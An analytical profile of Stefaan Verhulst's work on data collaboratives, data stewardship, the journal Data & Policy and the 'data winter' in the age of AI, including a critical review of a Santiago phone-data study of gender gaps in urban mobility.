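The gap between men and women was wider among poorer people. Men had 1.66 more main locations than women in the richest group and 2.50 more in the poorest. By these figures, the gap was also about 0.6 of a location wider in cells with a public transport stop. Men who lived in a cell with a stop had 1.39 more main locations than men who did not, while for women the difference was only 0.76. This compares different neighbourhoods, so it does not show what a new stop would do.

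Across 51 municipalities, the gap tended to be smaller where women's employment was closer to men's, and larger where fertility was higher. Differences in education were mostly not significantly associated with it. Women were also relatively more likely to visit areas near hospitals, shopping malls and taxi stands. The team suggested that women may do more to care for relatives in hospital, but a call near a hospital does not show that the caller went in. More generally, phone records cannot show whether a woman who does not travel across the city is unable to or does not want to.

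The study is good evidence that the gap existed among these customers, but much weaker evidence about its causes. It is weakest on the collaborative's fourth step. Gauvin and colleagues considered policy recommendations beyond their scope, but they noted that Chile's transport ministry had planned in 2018 to measure gender differences in three cities, and offered their method as a cheap way to do it. Neither their article nor Data2X's brief for policymakers, *Gender Gaps in Urban Mobility* (2019), reports that anyone changed a bus route because of the study.

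### Privacy, consent and goodwill

Records of where people make calls are sensitive even without names. Telefónica replaced each phone number with a code before the analysis, but each phone kept the same code throughout, so the records still showed each person's pattern of movement. Someone who already knew a few places a person had been might be able to tell which pattern was theirs.

Verhulst and his co-authors acknowledged such concerns and listed their safeguards. The records never left the company's systems, and researchers outside Chile received only aggregated results. The team left out towers with fewer than three phones and did not try to link the records to other data about individuals. They concluded that the benefits of using phone data can outweigh the risks, especially when the data is aggregated. They also argued that phones switch between antennas so often that identifying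 anyone would be extremely hard. That argument is less convincing, because the records were regular enough for the team to assign every user a home cell. The strict limits on who could see the records did more to protect people than the switching did.

Consent is a separate problem, since people can object to how their data is used even if it does not expose them. Telefónica knew its customers' sex from their subscriptions and their social class from the pay slips they had shown to get a contract. The article's section on ethics does not mention asking customers whether researchers could use this information. Asking would have been difficult, and the people who agreed might not have been typical.

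The GovLab's later answer is a "social licence", a community's acceptance that a use of data is legitimate, beyond what the law requires. The lab has run projects on the idea, and Data Stewards, a news page that carries Verhulst's posts, summarises a paper proposing to build it into the governance of European health data. Seeking a social licence is more realistic than asking hundreds of thousands of people one by one. But a community may accept a study that some of its members object to, and their records may still be included.

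The third objection is that a data collaborative lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In Santiago, contracts and privacy rules kept the raw records on Telefónica's servers. The team said it could let other researchers query those servers on request, so fully checking the results required the cooperation of both the team and the company. The article expressed hope for more partnerships in response, but that does not solve the problem.

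Verhulst's more recent work takes it more seriously. In summer 2026 he led an online session on how AI is speeding up a "data winter", a decline in access to data for public-interest uses. The GovLab reports that the session considered data commons, in which several organisations pool data under shared rules, as one response. A commons makes users less dependent on any single company, but organisations still have to agree to contribute data. The paper that Data Stewards summarises calls for using Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a legal right to some data. That right does not depend on goodwill, but it covers only the largest online platforms and search engines, so it would not have given researchers access to a Chilean phone company's records.

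### Two universities

Noveck became a professor at Northeastern University in Boston in July 2021, according to Northeastern University College of Engineering's *Beth Simone Noveck*. She directs both the university's Burnes Center for Social Change and The GovLab, which Burnes Center for Social Change's *Beth Simone Noveck* calls the center's "partner project". Verhulst stayed at NYU as a research professor at the Tandon School. On The GovLab's current team page, Noveck's entry lists her as directing the lab from Northeastern, while Verhulst's still places the lab at NYU.

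The same page now gives Verhulst's role only as "Co-Founder". The older version had that heading too, but the biography below it gave his title as "Co-Founder, Chief of R&D, and Director of the Data Program". That version dates from 2024 or later, because it includes a job Noveck took up that year, and it lists her book *Reboot* as forthcoming. The newer version lists the book as a 2026 publication. The lab therefore dropped the longer title between 2024 and 2026, several years after Noveck's move.

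No source explains the change or gives an exact date. It may only be a rewording of his biography, since NYU Tandon's faculty page still lists Verhulst as chief research and development officer and the newer GovLab text says he holds a leadership position. He also still works with the lab, and in September 2026 he led another session that it organised with The Data Tank.

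## Data & Policy, The Data Tank and work on data stewardship

In June 2019 Cambridge University Press opened *Data & Policy*, an open-access journal on how data and public policy affect each other. The journal lists Verhulst as one of three editors-in-chief, with Zeynep Engin of the organisation Data for Policy and the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft. The three share the final say over the journal's decisions, although several biographies call Verhulst "the" editor-in-chief.

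The journal grew out of the Data for Policy conferences, which began at the University of Cambridge in 2015 and which Verhulst now co-chairs. The organisers wanted somewhere to continue the discussion between meetings. By June 2023 the conferences had received 650 submissions from 1,530 authors in 73 countries, as Engin, Gardner and colleagues report in *Unleashing collective intelligence for public decision-making* (2024).

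### Why governments are slow to use data

The journal's opening editorial, *Data & Policy* (2019) by Verhulst, Engin and Crowcroft, tries to explain why governments lagged behind businesses in using data. Many governments had run successful trials, but few had changed how they normally worked.

The editors give eight reasons. Officials often do not know what data science can do, and few have the technical skills to use it. They have also become wary since the public turned against the way some companies handle personal data. Much of the data they need belongs to companies or sits in another department. Policy specialists and technical specialists rarely meet, and they have different values and vocabularies. Little research shows that data improves policy, which makes it hard to argue for more of it. Scientists also disagree about how far correlations in a large dataset can replace a theory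 of causes, especially when nobody can trace how a program reached its result. Finally, the editors want a theory of "policy–data interactions", a general account of how data systems and policy systems affect each other.

The shortage of evidence is the most awkward of these for the editors, who consider themselves advocates of more data. They promised to publish sceptics too.

They also changed the usual format of an academic article. Each article includes a short, plain-language statement of its significance for policymakers. This addresses one of the mismatches that Price and Verhulst had listed in 2008, between long research and policymakers' need for something short. Authors must also link to their data or explain why they cannot share it. In addition to articles, the editors invited proposals, posters and descriptions of unsolved policy problems.

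It does nothing about another mismatch on that list, between peer review and political viability. The editorial states that the journal is about policymaking, not politics, and its eight reasons why officials ignore evidence omit a major one, which is that a government may understand the data and dislike what it shows.

### What a data steward does

Verhulst's main answer to these obstacles is the data steward, a person or team responsible for making an organisation's data available for public-interest reuse. Many organisations already employ people with this title, but they mostly serve their own organisation. *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (Verhulst, 2026) describes three existing kinds. Business stewards look after the meaning and quality of particular datasets, technical stewards store and secure them, and coordinating stewards keep departments to the same standards.

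An organisation may refuse outside requests for data that the law allows it to share, because no employee is responsible for handling them and working out how to share the data. Verhulst complains that data governance "enables too little", and he wants organisations to worry about "missed use" as well as misuse.

His 2025 paper "Data Stewardship Decoded" separates four meanings of stewardship, which he summarises in the later paper:

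- a set of skills
- a role within an organisation
- an intermediary between organisations, such as a data collaborative
- a set of guiding principles

A course can teach data stewardship skills, but only an employer can create the steward's role and give its holder authority over data. An intermediary can broker an agreement with a company that has no steward, but someone at the company still has to approve it. Leo Ferres was well placed to help in the Santiago project because he held a post on each side.

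Verhulst says a data steward has three duties: to collaborate, to protect and to act. At a phone company, for example, the steward would ask transport planners what they needed to know and whether phone records could answer it. The steward would then decide who could see the records, and in how much detail, while protecting customers' privacy. Afterwards the steward would check that the planners used the results, which is the step with the least evidence in the Santiago project. Verhulst notes that a Canadian standard on data stewardship includes the same three duties.

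Verhulst gives two reasons why AI makes data stewardship more necessary. AI increases what an organisation can learn from old data, so society loses more when the organisation refuses to share it. But the race to train AI systems has made data holders more suspicious of anyone who asks, so each agreement takes more work. He gave Kapur a third, more technical reason in *A Q&A with Stefaan Verhulst* (2025). Most rules for managing data are designed for tables and databases, while AI can now also use video, audio and social media posts, whose origin and accuracy are harder to record.

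A data steward has to both promote reuse and judge whether it is safe, so a steward whose employer counts successful partnerships has a reason to play down the risks. Verhulst partly avoids this problem by treating stewardship as an addition to data governance, which would still set the rules, but he does not say who should win when the steward and the compliance department disagree.

### The Data Tank and its courses

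Verhulst and Julia Stamm presented The Data Tank in Brussels on 6 March 2023. In an interview for Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Much of the data is hoarded*, Stamm called it a "think and do tank" that would test its ideas with communities. Verhulst, its principal scientific advisor, gave examples of data it might reuse, such as financial transactions, which could help people understand addictive behaviour or show how families were coping economically, and phone records, which could help with urban planning.

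The two also announced a Social License Lab. Verhulst compared the social licence with Creative Commons licences, which let authors permit certain uses of their work in advance, and hoped for something equally simple for data. The comparison looks weaker now. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) write that Creative Commons-style licences often get contributors nothing in return when machines reuse material on a huge scale.

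Training is the best-documented part of The Data Tank's work, and it began at The GovLab. The GovLab's *Introducing DataStewards.net* (2026) traces the training from a network for data stewards, started eight years earlier, to an academy in 2020 and an online course Verhulst made with LinkedIn Learning in 2024. The two organisations have since held courses and events in Berlin, Brussels, Zürich, Milan and Annapolis, and in March 2026 they put their training on a joint website.

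The course they advertised for Brussels in February 2026 shows what they teach. Behluli and Doité (2025), in *Stewarding Data Strategically and Responsibly for Smarter Cities and Regions*, describe a five-day programme led by Verhulst and run with FARI, a Brussels institute for AI. It follows the Data Stewardship Canvas, a worksheet that takes an organisation through the planning of a data project:

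1. Participants decide what question they want data to answer.
2. They work out why a data holder would want to take part.
3. They find out what data exists and match it to the question, including the legal and technical arrangements.
4. They plan how a decision-maker will use the findings.
5. They choose how to measure the project's effects.

Each participant then writes a data reuse strategy for their own employer and presents it online. The organisers had recently added material on generative AI, and on preparing data for it, to the Canvas. The course took at most 20 people and cost €3,000 each, or €2,400 for people from public bodies and civil society.

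Starting with the question is sensible because it reverses the usual order in open data, where a government publishes what it has and hopes somebody needs it. Mark Herringer, a former participant who runs the health facility data platform Healthsites.io, said that publishing data this way had not always worked.

The GovLab counts more than 8,500 learners. Most of them probably studied online, since it would take 425 courses of 20 people to reach that number. The figure measures interest in the subject, but not how many learners later worked as stewards or wrote a strategy that their employer adopted.

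### Do projects stall for want of stewards?

The case for training stewards depends on Verhulst's claim that many data projects stall at the pilot stage and that a lack of stewards is a major reason. The Data Tank's *Data Stewards* (2024) reports that he made this argument at a Brussels event in October 2024.

*Designing data collaboratives governance dimensions for long term stability*, an empirical study published in *Data & Policy* in 2024, describes difficulty getting beyond the pilot stage as a major limit on what data collaboratives achieve. Most are small, one-off initiatives, so they have little time to show results, and without results they find it hard to keep their partners. Federico Bartolomucci and Francesco Leoni also write that collaboratives often fail to get past the pilot stage.

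The evidence for the second half of the claim is thin. At the Brussels event, three people who had taken the training described how it helped them. Bart Rosseau of the Flemish government's digital agency said stewards get departments talking to each other and give them a common language. Juliana Outes Velarde, a steward at an Oxford research centre, said the human side of data sharing was vital. None of the three compared a project that had a steward with one that did not. Their experience makes the claim plausible, but people who choose a course and then speak at its organiser's event are likely to think well of it.

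The GovLab had made a similar claim in 2020 in *Wanted Data Stewards*, which states that collaboratives do best when the organisations holding data give a person or team the power to start and coordinate them. It cites a European Commission expert group in support. But Verhulst was a member of that group, and in March 2020 he offered to coordinate a committee to design a network of stewards, as the European Commission's *Pledge* (2020) records. The group's endorsement is therefore not independent of the people who proposed the idea.

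Other researchers explain the failures differently. Bartolomucci and Leoni emphasise how partners design a collaborative's governance. In *3 barriers to successful data collaboratives*, Bartolomucci draws on more than a hundred cases and reports that partners often feel isolated because they have no proven model to copy. A steward might help with both problems, but so might a good template or a standard contract.

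Verhulst's own later work also weakens the claim. Zable and Verhulst list weak incentives, unclear benefits, legal uncertainty, technical complexity and high costs among the reasons data sharing has disappointed. They warn that stewards will face many of the same obstacles unless they have a clear mandate, lasting funding and enforceable rules. On this view, a steward is one of several things a project needs, and the others may be harder to find.

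A fair test would follow similar projects for several years after their first funding ended and compare those with a steward to those without. The comparison would still need care, because organisations that appoint stewards are probably keener on sharing already. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to believe that stewards help, but the evidence does not support calling their absence a major cause of failure.

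### Generative AI and the data winter

Verhulst's public comments on AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about data. He told Kapur, a senior fellow at The GovLab, that AI's performance depends on better data as well as better models. He describes "AI-ready" data as well labeled and traceable to its origin, with efforts made to reduce its biases. Much existing data does not meet this standard, which he considers one cause of the data winter. He took that name from the "AI winters", periods when AI research stagnated.

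Verhulst's *The emergence of a data winter* lists eight causes, including cuts to government open data, institutions' growing fear of risk, geopolitical rivalry and the closing of private platforms. Generative AI contributes by prompting data holders to restrict access. In an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, he describes how developers copied large parts of the web without asking, to train commercial models. News organisations, universities and other holders responded by blocking automated access, sometimes even to material that was not sensitive. Social media companies closed or began charging for the interfaces that researchers had used, so an academic studying misinformation can lose access to data because of AI developers' copying.

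Verhulst argued in *The Weaponisation of Openness* (October 2025) that openness had become a justification for extraction. Governments and researchers published data to serve the public, and a few corporations used it to train models that those corporations control. He still wants data to be available, but he now puts more weight on who may use it and for what.

Two speakers at a GovLab summit in September 2025 gave a different picture. Verhulst had opened the summit by announcing a "Fourth Wave" of open data, in which open data improves AI and AI makes open data easier to use. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Access, Readiness, and Governance in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, replied that most of the world was still in the first wave, producing data and opening it up. Johannes Jütting of PARIS21, a partnership that supports official statistics,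 saw a "summer" in national statistics, because more than 162 countries had become better at producing and managing them. Both comments are compatible with Verhulst's view, since a country can produce more data while its companies share less, but they suggest that the data winter describes rich countries and large platforms better than the rest of the world.

Verhulst argues mainly from examples that access to data is declining, and nobody has measured the overall trend. In The Data Tank's *AI Summer, Data Winter* (2026), he criticises Stanford's annual AI Index for tracking investment and performance but not access to data. He proposes indicators such as how easily independent researchers can examine training data and how many legal barriers block sharing between sectors. These would be useful and would let others check his claim.

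The same article mixes two kinds of shortage. One is "peak data", the idea that developers may run out of high-quality human writing to train on, which some projections put between 2026 and 2032. The other is enclosure, where data exists but its holders will not share it. Stewards can help with enclosure but cannot create more human writing. Verhulst suggests that peak data could limit AI's progress, yet the AI Index he discusses shows capability still rising quickly. His case is stronger for enclosure, which already affects researchers and public bodies whether or not the leading models keep improving.

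### Remedies and a critic

In *Legitimate data access will determine whether European science has a bright or bleak future* (2026), a commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Verhulst proposes three remedies for European science. Scientists, funders and communities should first agree on which questions matter most, so that requests for data have a clear purpose. Researchers should seek a social licence as well as individual consent, because a model trained on millions of records affects groups of people, not only those who consented. Institutions should also employ data stewards, because a legal right to data does not by itself produce a workable agreement.

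He told CEPA's readers that he also wanted "data libraries" for public-interest AI, a modern equivalent of the 2,509 public libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid for. The data libraries would curate datasets and give priority to researchers and charities that cannot get data elsewhere. Institutions would run them jointly, but he does not say who would pay for them.

Such libraries are a form of data commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI collectively, treats The GovLab's 2024 blueprint for data commons as proof that people are building them, but finds that the blueprint, as a practitioner report, lacks a structure for comparing institutions. Some criticism is natural, since the paper offers a competing taxonomy, but comparison does matter here. The paper contrasts Common Voice, a collection of speech donated by volunteers, with large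 datasets that developers scraped from the web. Both are open, but only Common Voice's contributors chose to take part. Verhulst and Price had made systematic comparison central to their work on media law.

Zable and Verhulst raise a harder problem for stewardship, drawing on two workshops in which 19 experts discussed how AI is changing data governance. In one example, from Taiwan, a navigation app showed accurate countdowns for red lights although the government had never released its traffic-signal data. The company worked out the timing from the movements of its users' vehicles, so a steward at the traffic authority would have had no request to approve or refuse. Zable and Verhulst conclude that rules must also cover what people infer from data, who can challenge an inference and who is affected by it. They acknowledge that the 19 experts are not a representative sample and that the results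 are not forecasts.

### Who governs open standards

In *From Open Standards to Openly Governed* (2026), Begoña Gonzalez Otero and Verhulst consider a similar question about control. Open geospatial standards are public specifications that allow maps, satellite images and location data from one organisation to work in another's software. They point out that "open" means anyone may read and use the document, but gives little information about who wrote it or who controls the systems that rely on it.

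They argue that a standards body's internal rules affect whether its standards continue to serve the public, but that control is moving away from these bodies anyway. Companies that run mapping services and cloud platforms increasingly decide how location data works in practice, through their product plans, prices and terms of service. National cloud and AI programmes shift that power again, but not back to the standards bodies.

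The two trends reinforce each other. If a standards body is badly run, its members have more reason to coordinate through a platform. Once they do, they have less reason to invest in the open standard, and the body weakens further. Users may then struggle to move their data to another provider, even though the standard remains free to read.

Gonzalez Otero and Verhulst propose that standards bodies review their purpose, principles, people and processes, and policies and practices. Voluntary bodies are largely free of the participation and transparency duties that bind formally recognised ones, so they would have to impose such duties on themselves where the law does not. Self-regulation has long had this problem, but the newer proposal relies more on internal reform than Price and Verhulst did in 2000, and a body may not want to reform if its leading members benefit from weak rules. Gonzalez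 Otero and Verhulst also concede that better internal rules cannot reach the platforms where much of the power now lies.

### Other posts

The GovLab's biography of Verhulst lists several advisory and research posts as current, but at least two are with groups that have finished their work. The European Commission's *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest* (2020) gives the dates of one group. The other completed its final report, the European Commission's *Empowering society by reusing privately held data for official statistics* (2022), in June 2022. The biography also still lists him as research director of the MacArthur network, whose funding ended in 2018.

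| Body | Verhulst's role | Dates on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission expert group on business-to-government data sharing | Member | November 2018 to December 2019 | Ended |
| Eurostat expert group on new data sources for official statistics | Member | Final report completed June 2022 | Ended, judging by the final report |
| Data for Children Collaborative with UNICEF | Chair | None | Listed as current; unconfirmed |
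| UNESCO Information Ethics Working Group | Member | None | Listed as current; unconfirmed |
| ISI Foundation, Turin | Researcher | None | Listed as current; unconfirmed |
| SMIT, a media and technology research centre at the Free University of Brussels (VUB) | Senior researcher | None | Listed as current; unconfirmed |
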